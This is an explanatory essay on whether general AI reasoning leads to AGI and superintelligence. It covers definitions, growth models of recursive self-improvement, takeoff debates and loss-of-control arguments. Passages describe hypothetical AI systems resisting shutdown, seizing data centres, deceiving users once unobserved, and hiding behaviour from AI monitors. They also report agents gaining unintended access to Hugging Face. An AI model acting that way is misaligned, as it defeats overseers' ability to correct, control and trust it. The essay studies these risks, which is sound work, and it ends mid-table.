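# General-purpose AI reasoning as a step toward AGI, and whether superintelligence would endanger social order

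## What is being claimed, and the terms it uses

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans across most or all cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every field. The largest AI companies openly aim to build AGI. Some researchers think superintelligence would soon follow and would leave people unable to govern themselves. Others call this speculation, or expect AI to change society at a pace institutions can handle. The worry depends on a chain of four claims.

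1. General reasoning is a step toward AGI. An AI system that can solve unfamiliar problems in many fields has part of what AGI requires. Controlled tests on new problems bear on this most directly, and surveys show how experts read the results.

2. AGI could lead to superintelligence. The usual mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. Nobody has watched this run its course, so the evidence consists of conceptual arguments, growth models, forecasts, and AI companies' measurements of how much of their own research AI already does.

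3. Superintelligence would endanger social order, meaning the arrangements by which people govern themselves, enforce rules and keep those in power dependent on their cooperation. In MIRI's *The Problem* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would pursue the wrong goals, and that the expected outcome is human extinction. Researchers call the state in which people can no longer stop or correct such systems loss of control. Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, raises a different danger: a company with superintelligence could use cyberattacks, political influence or new weapons to seize power. The evidence is mostly argument, with some indirect help from the behaviour of weaker systems in tests and in real incidents.

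4. Competition makes a careless crossing more likely. OpenAI wrote in its Charter of 2018 that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that came close first. Formal models and simulation games of a race bear on this claim, as do the decisions of companies and governments during 2026.

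People can accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone may think superintelligence would be ruinous but doubt that anyone will build it. Segal says superintelligence is "not a given". He wants the United States to keep its lead over China through rules that support innovation, while others see the same rivalry as a reason to slow down. Gradualists expect AI capabilities, or their effects on society, to grow in steps without a sudden break. Many of them dispute that AGI would lead to superintelligence, though some still rate the danger as high.

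### From Good's "intelligence explosion" to GPT-6

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good described an "intelligence explosion", in which a machine better than people at every intellectual task designs a still better one. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the later phrase "artificial general intelligence" to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, who coined it independently in 2001. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the fear of losing control of such a machine to a wide readership. The argument was about hypothetical machines until March 2023, when *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, by Bubeck, Chandrasekaran and colleagues at Microsoft, an investor in OpenAI, claimed that an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 was an early and still incomplete AGI. The Decoder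 noted that the paper called it only a first step. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied, in a column carried by Communications of the ACM, that a calculator or Siri might count as an early and incomplete AGI too. He objected to the wording as much as to the claim about GPT-4, which no result could refute without an agreed line where "incomplete" AGI begins.

The systems have improved a great deal since then, but the dispute is much the same. In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its president Greg Brockman said he personally thought AGI was here, and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang said it had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold, and no generally accepted test exists. Marcus responded to Huang with ten tasks that he and Miles Brundage had drawn up; success at eight would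 be strong evidence of generality.

*GPT-6能力显著提升但业界仍未就AGI达成共识* (2026), an essay on the Chinese technology site 虎嗅网, reports Brockman's answer when a reporter asked whether he was formally declaring AGI. He said the term no longer had any bearing on OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft and was now more of a spiritual idea. The agreement had once required a system to be able to earn early investors about $100 billion to qualify as AGI, according to The Decoder, which cited The Information. People can agree on every test result and still disagree about where to draw the line for AGI, so the essay is wrong to treat the present disagreement as proof that AGI has not arrived.

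### General reasoning and narrow skill

General reasoning is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems across many fields without being built or trained for each one. Narrow skill is strong performance at one or a few tasks that the system's makers chose in advance. The standard example of narrow skill is AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which plays as well as the best professionals and does nothing else. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) notes that one AI system could write a child's bedtime story and another could beat anyone at Go, but no single system at the time could do both.

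ARC-AGI-3, a test of general reasoning, places an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps to complete a task) in an unfamiliar interactive environment without written instructions. The agent has to work out what the goal is and how the environment behaves, and plan. The AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% under the standard set-up. The test's makers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

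Good answers in many subjects are weaker evidence of general reasoning. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, and that developers can increase skill with enough training data without producing any general reasoning; *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) discusses his argument alongside the later debate. When a language model passes exams in law and chemistry, the result alone doesn't show whether it reasoned its way to the answers or had trained on thousands of similar questions.

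### Three definitions of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sorts systems by breadth (narrow or general) and by performance. "Emerging" performance equals or slightly exceeds that of an unskilled person. The higher levels compare the system with adults who have the relevant skill. "Competent" starts at the 50th percentile, "Expert" at the 90th and "Virtuoso" at the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone. A general system must reach a level on most cognitive tasks to be rated at that level, but physical tasks are not required. In September 2023 the group, all at Google DeepMind, rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI". They thought "Competent AGI" came closest to what most earlier writers had meant by AGI. They left open which tasks should count and what share of them a system must pass.

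*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) requires an AGI to be at least as versatile and as skilled at mental tasks as a well-educated adult, and scores models out of 100. The score covers ten abilities, worth ten points each: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, vision, hearing and speed. These abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human cognition behind most modern intelligence tests. GPT-4 scored 27 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 57. The score for on-the-spot reasoning rose from 0 to 7, while both models scored 0 for long-term memory storage. Better reasoning is a step toward AGI on this measure, but it can contribute at most 10 of the 100 points by itself.

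With equal weights, a high total can hide a serious weakness in one ability. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing from one session to the next is generally intelligent, whatever its total. Hendrycks and colleagues partly concede the problem. They warn that a system could score 90 and still have a kind of amnesia, and they advise evaluators to report the whole profile. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that the theory fixes the list of abilities, but evaluators still choose the weights and decide how to adapt human tests to machines. Burnell and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, have since proposed a profile of ten faculties, each measured against a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They consider existing benchmarks inadequate for measuring this profile, with large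 gaps in areas such as learning and attention.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues agree that economic value offers a yardstick, but object that some intelligent activity has no clear price and that a capable system may produce no economic value for legal or social reasons. They place OpenAI's threshold at "Virtuoso AGI", three levels above their rating of ChatGPT.

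The same system can therefore meet one definition and not another. The verdicts on the two hypothetical systems in the table follow from the wording of the definitions.

| System | Levels (Morris and colleagues) | Ten abilities (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Economic (OpenAI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The GPT-4 generation, 2023 | "Emerging AGI" | No: GPT-4 scored 27 | No |
| Hypothetical: outperforms people at most paid work, stores no new long-term memories | Unclear: a general system must be able to learn new skills | No: 90 at most | Yes, if highly autonomous |
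| Hypothetical: matches a well-educated adult on all ten abilities, has no specialist expertise | At least "Emerging AGI" | Yes: 100 | No: specialists do most paid work better |

### How high the bar for superintelligence sits

Morris and colleagues reserve the term superintelligence for a general system that outperforms every human at a wide range of tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) compares the system with whole organisations instead. By its definition, a superintelligence would reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology, and would finish perhaps ten times sooner.

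Superintelligence looks close to AGI if we use the lower bar, but a machine that outdoes each individual would not obviously outdo a government. It might if its owner could run millions of copies, which Genewein and colleagues count as a single system. The threat to social order is easier to see with the higher bar, which is further from AGI. An argument that uses the lower bar to show that superintelligence is close and the higher one to show that it is dangerous leaves out how a machine would get from the first to the second.

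### Safety-relevant steps

A safety-relevant step is a change in capability large enough that developers or governments would have to take precautions that earlier systems did not need.

A system can be such a step without being AGI, because one dangerous ability may be enough. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before AGI, including a system that can engineer a pandemic pathogen and one that can run multi-stage cyber campaigns against power grids or banks. Neither needs good hearing or a long-term memory like a person's. A rising AGI score is also a poor gauge of rising danger, because some of the abilities it counts add little risk. GPT-5 gained six points over GPT-4 for hearing, nearly as many as for reasoning, but better speech recognition hardly calls for new containment.

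Morris and colleagues also argue that risk depends on the order in which a system gains abilities and on how much autonomy it has. Strong chemical engineering skills without equally strong ethical reasoning could be dangerous. The same system also poses different risks when a person approves each of its actions than when it acts alone. Precautions can be tied directly to specifics like these. For example, Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, based containment and deployment measures on particular dangerous capabilities, which did not require an agreed definition of AGI.

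### Three things "gradual" can mean

When people call AI progress gradual, they may mean that capabilities rise smoothly, that society adopts them slowly, or that harm arrives slowly.

Disputes about takeoff, the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, are usually about capabilities. Smooth growth can still be fast. Genewein and colleagues multiply three yearly growth factors: 1.5 for computing power per dollar, 2.5 for investment in hardware and 3 for the efficiency of algorithms. The product is about 11, which they round down to 10. At that rate, effective compute would grow ten-billion-fold in ten years. They do not know how capabilities would respond. Progress could be steady and slow if each new capability needs exponentially more compute, but growth could be faster than exponential, at least for a time, if AI systems speed up AI research enough. They suggest that a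 series of transformative changes may describe the future better than a single large break at AGI.

Slow adoption is about diffusion, the spread of a technology through firms and institutions after its invention. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold that AI is a "normal technology" in this respect. Capabilities could still jump while diffusion is slow, because a company can use its best system internally long before anyone else does. Segal notes that breakthroughs inside the labs may catch governments unprepared. Adoption could also surge without any improvement in capabilities if computing became much cheaper. Genewein and colleagues estimate that if computing costs fall fourfold a year, computing work that costs $1 billion today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

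Harm may not follow the same pace as progress in capabilities. AI systems could get steadily better at cyberattacks for years and do little damage until an attack first gets through a power grid's defences. Someone who expects smooth progress can therefore expect sudden harm. Someone can also expect capabilities to rise rapidly and people to lose control slowly, as officials and managers hand decisions to AI systems one at a time. A slow loss of control would leave more time to respond, if people noticed what they were giving up while they could still take it back.

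## Arguments that general reasoning leads to superintelligence, and how fast

General reasoning may matter more than another narrow skill because it transfers to tasks that nobody prepared the system for. A company can also run many copies of such a system at once and set them to work on AI research. Most people who expect superintelligence think it will come from AI systems doing this research, through recursive self-improvement. Their case depends heavily on how far AI abilities transfer, how much extra copies add and how good AI systems are at research.

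### Transfer, copying and research

AI abilities transfer unevenly. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI algorithms, from "broad" ones, which raise economic output. The nine economists think a runaway acceleration is more likely in narrow capabilities, at least in the near term. AI would then advance quickly where a computer can check the answer, as in software, games and mathematics, and lag in messier work. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel believes in fast progress, but in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) he argues that today's models lack basic learning abilities and are less productive as a result.

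However, the argument doesn't require AI systems' abilities to transfer to every job at the start. The systems could be poor managers and still speed up AI research, though they would have to gain the missing abilities later to count as superintelligent. Cunningham and colleagues suggest how this might happen: a system good at little besides improving algorithms could discover a way for models to learn from far fewer examples, and progress would then spread to other fields.

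Hyperdimensional's newsletter essay *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* predicts that the effective workforce of each leading American AI company will grow from a few thousand to tens of thousands within a year or two, and then to hundreds of thousands, nearly all of them AI agents. But a hundredfold increase in workers will not produce a hundredfold increase in research, because each agent occupies chips, copies of one model probably share its blind spots, and some work has to wait for the results of other work. Phil Trammell of the research institute Epoch AI argued in a July 2026 report, which *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) cites, that limits on parallel work could delay runaway growth even after AI does all the research.

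How good AI systems are at research depends on the kind of research. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a test by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The test is based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, in which 82 successive improvements had made training 33 times faster. METR estimates, very uncertainly, that people needed about 16 hours for each further 1% gain in speed, and spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version to improve, with up to $10,000 to spend on computing. AI agents have made only small contributions so far. The contest is a hard test because people had already found the easy improvements. On other optimisation problems, according to Cunningham and colleagues, AI models generally beat people who have between 8 and 40 hours, but they do badly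 at complex debugging.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) interprets I. J. Good's 1965 idea of an intelligence explosion as a feedback process in technology. The process can involve AI agents, human staff, automated tests and data centres together, so it does not require a single program to rewrite itself. Greater AI participation does not show that such a process has begun, because each round of improvement must also increase the capacity to make the next one.

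### A model of the feedback

Economists can state that condition exactly using a model of research that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of AI technology, measured, for example, by how little computing power is needed to reach a given performance. Research effort improves A at a rate of (effort)^λ·A^φ.

The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps at any one time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the improvement. λ is lower when researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent φ measures how past progress affects further progress. It is positive if earlier discoveries make later ones easier, and negative if the remaining ideas get harder to find.

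Now let AI do the research. If K copies are running and the ability of each is proportional to A, their total effort is K·A. Putting K·A in place of effort gives

dA/dt = K^λ·A^(φ+λ)

where dA/dt is the speed at which A rises. Dividing by A gives the growth rate, K^λ·A^(φ+λ−1). With K fixed, growth accelerates if φ+λ is above 1, stays constant if it equals 1, and slows if it is below 1. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−φ−λ) times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling always takes 12 months.

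| φ+λ | Second doubling | Third doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 9.1 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 15.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

Small differences in the exponent have large effects after a few rounds. At 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. No real technology becomes infinitely good, so the exponent would have to fall at some point, but the model gives no way to predict when. At 0.8, progress slows but continues, and ten doublings still make A about a thousand times higher with no additional chips.

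People use "recursive self-improvement" for all of these cases, which causes confusion. According to a METR (2026) note by two of the economists, some writers apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI improvement, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for AI research that runs without people. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI, uses "weak recursion" for a technology that is a key input to its own production, and points out that researchers have long used AI to improve AI. All three rows of the table would count as weak recursion. Cunningham and colleagues ask instead whether acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that AI progress keeps speeding up without more human researchers or computing power.

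Reported values of φ alone are well below 1 in industries from farming to semiconductors, so steady progress has required more and more researchers. Studies of software and AI algorithms also find no self-sustaining acceleration from past progress alone. The case for such acceleration in AI rests on the extra λ, which enters the exponent because better AI is both a product of research effort and a source of more of it.

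### When research also needs computing power

The simple model leaves out experiments. An AI researcher with a promising idea for training usually has to test it, which takes chips and time. To include experiments, suppose that thinking and experiments contribute equally to research effort, and that E is a fixed stock of chips for experiments:

dA/dt = (K·A)^(λ/2)·E^(λ/2)·A^φ

The exponent on A is now φ+λ/2. If φ is 0.5 and λ is 0.7, the exponent falls from 1.2 to 0.85. After a first doubling of 12 months, the second then takes 13.3 months instead of 10.4, so progress slows rather than accelerates, even though the AI researchers are just as capable. If thinking cannot replace experiments at all, additional AI labour eventually adds nothing, the exponent falls to φ, and the second doubling takes about 17 months.

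These examples also show why overall progress rises much less than research productivity. Linch (2026) argues in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research* that physicists who thought twice as fast would not have halved the time to build the atomic bomb. With the numbers above, AI would have to multiply the thinking by about seven to double the pace of progress.

Nobody knows how well thinking can substitute for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite one attempt to estimate this from price changes, but it was inconclusive. They also cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 90% of its 2024 research computing on experiments and 10% on final training runs. Experiments therefore use a lot of computing, but a company that runs many because they are useful might still manage with fewer. Cunningham and colleagues propose that AI companies give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour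 and computing power and compare their progress. A cheaper option would be to ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the staff, twice the chips, or both.

Better algorithms could loosen the limit by reducing the computing power some experiments need, so the same chips can run more of them. Better AI could also loosen it by earning money, which buys more chips. Cunningham and colleagues treat the money as a separate feedback loop and show that it can help to sustain an acceleration that algorithms alone would not. This loop is slower, though, because it depends on building chip factories and data centres. They also note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

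Acceleration could also be temporary. Suppose training costs divide equally between two processes, and AI research makes one of them almost free. The total cost falls by almost half, but further progress then depends on improving the other process. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes "growth spurts" and think AI is likely to produce them, because it helps more with some parts of model training than with others. The first months of a growth spurt could look just like the start of a lasting acceleration.

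### Thorstad's objections and a rough calibration

The philosopher David Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average person. He argues that a claim of such unusual growth needs strong evidence, and that growth usually slows because of bottlenecks, physical limits and the increasing difficulty of finding good ideas. Keeping computer chips improving at their historical pace, for example, came to require about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. He adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, as in chess.

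The chip example is good evidence that ideas get harder to find, but it doesn't settle the case of AI. Chips did not design their successors, so the extra researchers had to come from outside. An AI system that can do research supplies some of that effort itself, though whether it supplies enough to offset the growing difficulty is an open question. The chess example depends partly on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithmic, so each equal gain in rating points multiplies the odds of winning by the same factor. In Cunningham and colleagues' model, the strength of the feedback loop doesn't depend on the scale used to measure capabilities.

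They make a rough attempt to measure it. Their condition multiplies three quantities, and acceleration is self-sustaining if the product is above 1.

The first is the return to research, which they put at about 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. The second is how much capabilities improve with better algorithms, which they put at about 6.5 using the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that combines results from many benchmarks. The third is how much each additional index point raises research effort, for which they have almost no direct evidence. To meet the condition, each point would have to raise research effort by about 15% (1 divided by 6.5). Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model made its research 15% more productive.

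The economists estimate the actual figure at about 9% per point. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since estimated in a survey that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' estimate is very likely too high, and conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough.

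The gap between 9% and 15% is not a comfortable margin, however. One estimate they list has algorithmic efficiency improving tenfold a year instead of threefold. If research effort still triples, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But engineers' productivity is only part of research, so the true gain per point may be well below 9%. The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, though, and the economists believe the return has been rising. METR's note describes the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". It lists several ways an acceleration could fizzle out and says that the evidence for none of them is overwhelming and that a long, rapid acceleration cannot be ruled out.

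### Yudkowsky and Hanson on a sudden takeoff

A single quantity, A, cannot show whether one project would get far ahead of all the others. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute now called MIRI, and the economist Robin Hanson debated that question on the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008.

Yudkowsky thought that one project's AI might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours. AI researchers can improve their tools, but they cannot redesign their own brains. An AI that could improve the part of itself that makes improvements would not have this limit. He also pointed to human evolution. Human brains are only a few times larger than chimpanzee brains and similar in general design, yet only humans build rockets. He reasoned that if a modest change in design made such a large difference once, a few insights in AI might do so again.

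Hanson agreed that growth could become extremely fast, but expected it to spread through the whole economy. He estimated in 2008 that if the next shift resembled those to farming and industry, the world economy would go from doubling about every 15 years to doubling in a week to a month. He doubted that a single team would take over, because most innovation consists of many small improvements that people in different places make, copy and trade. He thought that intelligence depends more on a large store of detailed knowledge than on a few deep principles, and that no small project could assemble that knowledge alone.

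Modern AI partly fits both accounts. Language models learn from an enormous body of human writing and require huge investment in computing, as Hanson's view would suggest. But one general training method has produced skill in many fields, which is closer to what Yudkowsky had in mind. Several companies have stayed near the lead so far, which is some evidence against one project getting far ahead of the others, but this evidence comes from a period when people still did most of the research.

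### Christiano's 2018 test

Paul Christiano, who had helped develop the training method behind modern chatbots, defined takeoff as slow in his 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* if world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles over a single year. Doubling in four years requires growth of about 19% a year. The world economy now grows at about 3%, so even a "slow" takeoff would be faster than any growth in economic history.

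Christiano thought slow takeoff more likely. He argued that before anyone builds AI that is superb at improving AI, somebody will probably build AI that is only fairly good at it, and that system would already be valuable enough for many companies to develop and sell. He also questioned the comparison with chimpanzees. Evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, so a large gain was available once that ability began to matter. AI developers are trying to make their systems useful at every stage, which leaves fewer large gains available. He thought slow takeoff meant that AI would transform the world earlier, because the weaker systems along the way would also have large effects.

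Yudkowsky was unconvinced, partly because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI from raising output much until very powerful systems already existed. This is a weakness of the test, which uses economic output to measure technology. Capabilities could rise smoothly inside an AI company while output barely moved, and the first effect visible in economic figures might then look like a sudden break. The test's result is also known only after a doubling has taken place.

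### What Christiano expects now

Christiano now expects much faster progress than he once did. He is on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but speaks for himself. In the first of three public lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, and that people could no more stop them than one person could stop the US military.

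Mathematics is his main example of how quickly things could change. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his claim that AI brought more advances in mathematics during October 2026 than the previous decade had. He asks what would happen if the same occurred in machine learning. He concedes that machine learning is messier and needs more computing power, but says it also attracts far more money and attention. Patel's *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) draws a similar parallel. Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, but earlier in the year thought it was most of a decade away.

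The comparison with mathematics supports the claim that AI can do difficult research, but it is weaker evidence of how fast AI research would then go, because a computer can often check a proof with little computation, while a new training method may need a large experiment to show whether it works. Christiano's interview with Patel, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length, offers an answer. He said the pace of AI progress appears to have roughly doubled over the previous 6 to 12 months despite diminishing returns and limited computing power. He relied partly on METR's finding at Anthropic, which Rodriguez discusses in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. But a temporary spurt would also produce a single doubling, and distinguishing it from sustained acceleration would require further speed-ups without a matching increase in chips or staff.

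His estimates are for different events under different conditions. He gave the earliest on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2023, and Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) reports those from September 2026.

| Date | Event | Estimate | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | AI able to build a Dyson sphere (a structure around a star that captures its energy) | 15% by 2030, 40% by 2040 | None stated |
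| September 2026 | Catastrophic loss of control | 4% within one year, 15% within three | None stated |
| November 2026 | Superintelligence within one year | About one in three | AI companies do not slow down |
| November 2026 | AI takeover within one year | Nearer 10% than 1% | Higher if companies go at full speed without precautions |
| November 2026 | AI takeover, with no date attached | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers build AI as fast as they can, in the easiest way |

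The coin-flip estimate therefore assumes that developers take the fastest route, which he does not expect. He hopes the actual probability is much lower, but he still calls the risk "exceptionally high" with realistic government responses. He also says that all these numbers are subjective opinions and that no quantitative model supports them. Infobae reports that his estimate for sustained acceleration rose from 50% to about two-thirds in two months, based on data he has little confidence in. He told Patel that his most obvious past error was expecting slower progress.

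Christiano's new timeline is hard to reconcile with his 2018 test for takeoff speed. Cunningham and colleagues describe AI's measured contribution to economic output as small. If superintelligence arrived within a year, there might be no time for output to double over four years before it doubled in one, unless the economy took several years to respond. Christiano could then be right that capabilities improve step by step, and the takeoff could still count as fast under his test.

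### Why a gradual takeoff might not be safe

People who expect a gradual takeoff have good reasons to fear it less than a sudden one. Researchers can study weaker systems before stronger ones exist, accidents may come early enough to learn from, and one company or government is less likely to gain an overwhelming lead over its rivals. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) explains why recursive self-improvement does not worry him much, though he says his "normal technology" view holds unless or until there is a discontinuity.

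These advantages help only if people can recognise the warning signs and act on them, and Christiano doubts both. In the interview he said that current risk assessment and governance are probably too immature for people to notice when things start to go wrong. BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* reports that he predicts people will soon find large parts of AI development extremely hard to follow. They would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, which might conceal what they were doing.

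Even a clear warning might not make stopping easy. Christiano told Patel that if a company paused after building a dangerous model, someone might steal the model or the methods behind it. The company would then face a competitor with the same technology and perhaps less caution. He wants better security and a slowdown now to make a later pause possible.

Gradual progress can also leave little time for safety research. Christiano thinks ten years of AI progress could fit into one. Each intermediate system might then be replaced after only a few weeks, and a safety team that needed three months to study one would fall several generations behind. Even if progress were slower, people could gradually lose control. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes one way this could happen, in which institutions come to depend on AI systems that pursue easily measured goals.

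## Arguments that superintelligence would endanger social order

Every government so far has depended on the labour, taxes and obedience of many people. Workers produce the goods, taxpayers fund the army, and soldiers, police and clerks carry out orders. Any of these groups can refuse. In March 1920 Wolfgang Kapp and rebel troops occupied Berlin and declared a new German government. Most senior civil servants would not work for him, the trade unions called a general strike, and he gave up after four days.

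This dependence doesn't make governments good, since a dictator can pay and arm a loyal minority and frighten everyone else into working. But even a dictator needs thousands of guards, informers and tax collectors, and has to keep them content enough not to change sides. Constitutions and elections constrain rulers partly because many people would stop cooperating with a ruler who ignored them.

Governments and companies need people to work for them, which gives them a practical reason to care what those people want. A government or company with superintelligence would lose that reason, because superintelligence could do the work, including the physical work if there were enough robots. AI systems might take power for themselves, a few people might use obedient AI systems to take it, or institutions might stop needing people without anybody seizing power.

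### Loss of control

The first of these dangers depends on whether very capable systems would have the same goals as people. In his 2012 paper *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. He argues that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal, which he calls the orthogonality thesis. For example, a machine could be a brilliant planner whose only final goal is to count grains of sand. The thesis implies that a machine will not automatically become kind as it learns more, but it doesn't show that developers are likely to build a machine with bad goals.

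His second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some things are useful for nearly any goal. Bostrom lists five: staying in existence, keeping one's current goals, becoming more intelligent, having better technology and acquiring resources. As a result, even a harmless-sounding goal could be dangerous. For example, a system whose only goal is to prove as many theorems as possible will prove fewer if somebody switches it off or gives it a different goal, and more if it controls more computers. It could therefore have reason to resist a shutdown or take over a data centre, even if it had no ill will towards people.

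The usefulness of power depends on the circumstances, though. A weak system that grabs computers will probably get caught, so cooperation serves its goal better. A system with a small, finite goal may also gain little from controlling a country. The argument is strongest for a system with open-ended goals and a good chance of success. Good behaviour from a weak system is limited evidence of how a strong one would behave, because a trustworthy system and a patient untrustworthy one would both cooperate while they were weak.

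MIRI applies this reasoning to AI as companies now build it. It argues that AI will not stall at human level, that superintelligence will pursue goals, that those goals will be wrong, and that such a system would be lethal. To support the first claim, it cites Go, where within about a year AI went from never winning a match against even the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. AlphaGo Zero, a successor to AlphaGo, surpassed every human player after three days, without access to any human games. MIRI also notes that transistors can switch at least ten million times faster than neurons can fire.

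Go is a favourable case for AI because its rules are fixed and a program can play against itself millions of times, whereas nobody can test government policies that way. But the first step of MIRI's argument requires only that AI progress need not stop at human ability, and the example supports that.

MIRI's main reason for the second step is that solving a long problem already involves pursuing a goal. A system that can run a two-year research project has to notice obstacles, find ways round them and keep going. Companies also have a reason to build such systems, since customers get more from an AI agent that doesn't need constant instructions.

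The third step is the most disputed. Developers adjust a modern AI system until its behaviour scores well, rather than writing a goal into it, and different goals can produce the same behaviour in training. For example, a system whose goal is to help its users and one whose goal is to get high ratings from them would both give good answers for as long as users could tell good answers from bad ones. Developers could not use ratings from that period to tell the two systems apart. The second might start to deceive its users once it could do so unnoticed.

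In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, takes the danger seriously but thinks it is too simple to assume that an AI system would single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. Models first learn from a vast amount of human writing and pick up many humanlike motives from it. Developers might then give models acceptable goals by strengthening some of these motives, without specifying every human value exactly. This is a good reason to doubt that anyone will build the grain-counting machine by accident. It is less reassuring about whether AI systems would seek power, because people with ordinary human motives have often sought it. Long training on difficult tasks could also change what a model learned from human writing.

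Even a system with bad goals would need some way to act on them, such as money, staff or passwords, and intelligence alone does not provide these. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a world with far more advanced AI in which people and organisations still hold control and a growing share of human work consists of controlling AI. Companies could limit what each system can reach, monitor it and shut it down automatically when it misbehaves. Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence, as people usually describe it, incoherent.

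These measures work only if companies use them, and companies have reasons to loosen them. An AI agent is more useful when it can spend money, log in to other systems and direct other agents. Agents may also gain access that nobody meant to give them, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, that a superintelligence at odds with humanity is fairly unlikely, mainly because he doubts that an AGI trying to gather resources and gain control would find a violent uprising the best method. It might do better by making itself so useful that people gave it both. But people could lose control that way too, and with less warning than in an uprising.

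Competing AI systems might also keep one another in check. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, discusses the computer scientist Boaz Barak's proposal that people use AI to monitor and control other AI. Well-behaved systems would stay ahead of badly behaved ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world. Barak thinks the present path leads to loss of control instead. Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a cap on the rate of progress, which Barak does not know how to set.

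A balance of power among AI systems would protect people only if enough of the systems acted on people's behalf. European empires checked one another's power in the nineteenth century and still divided up most of Africa. AI systems with similar training may also share a flaw, so one that monitors another could miss the behaviour it was meant to catch.

### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith tried to estimate the probability of this kind of danger in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He considered AI systems that outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as science or military strategy, and that make plans and understand how gaining power would affect them. He divided the argument into six premises and estimated the chance that all of them would come true by 2070, giving each premise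 a probability that assumes the earlier ones hold.

| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
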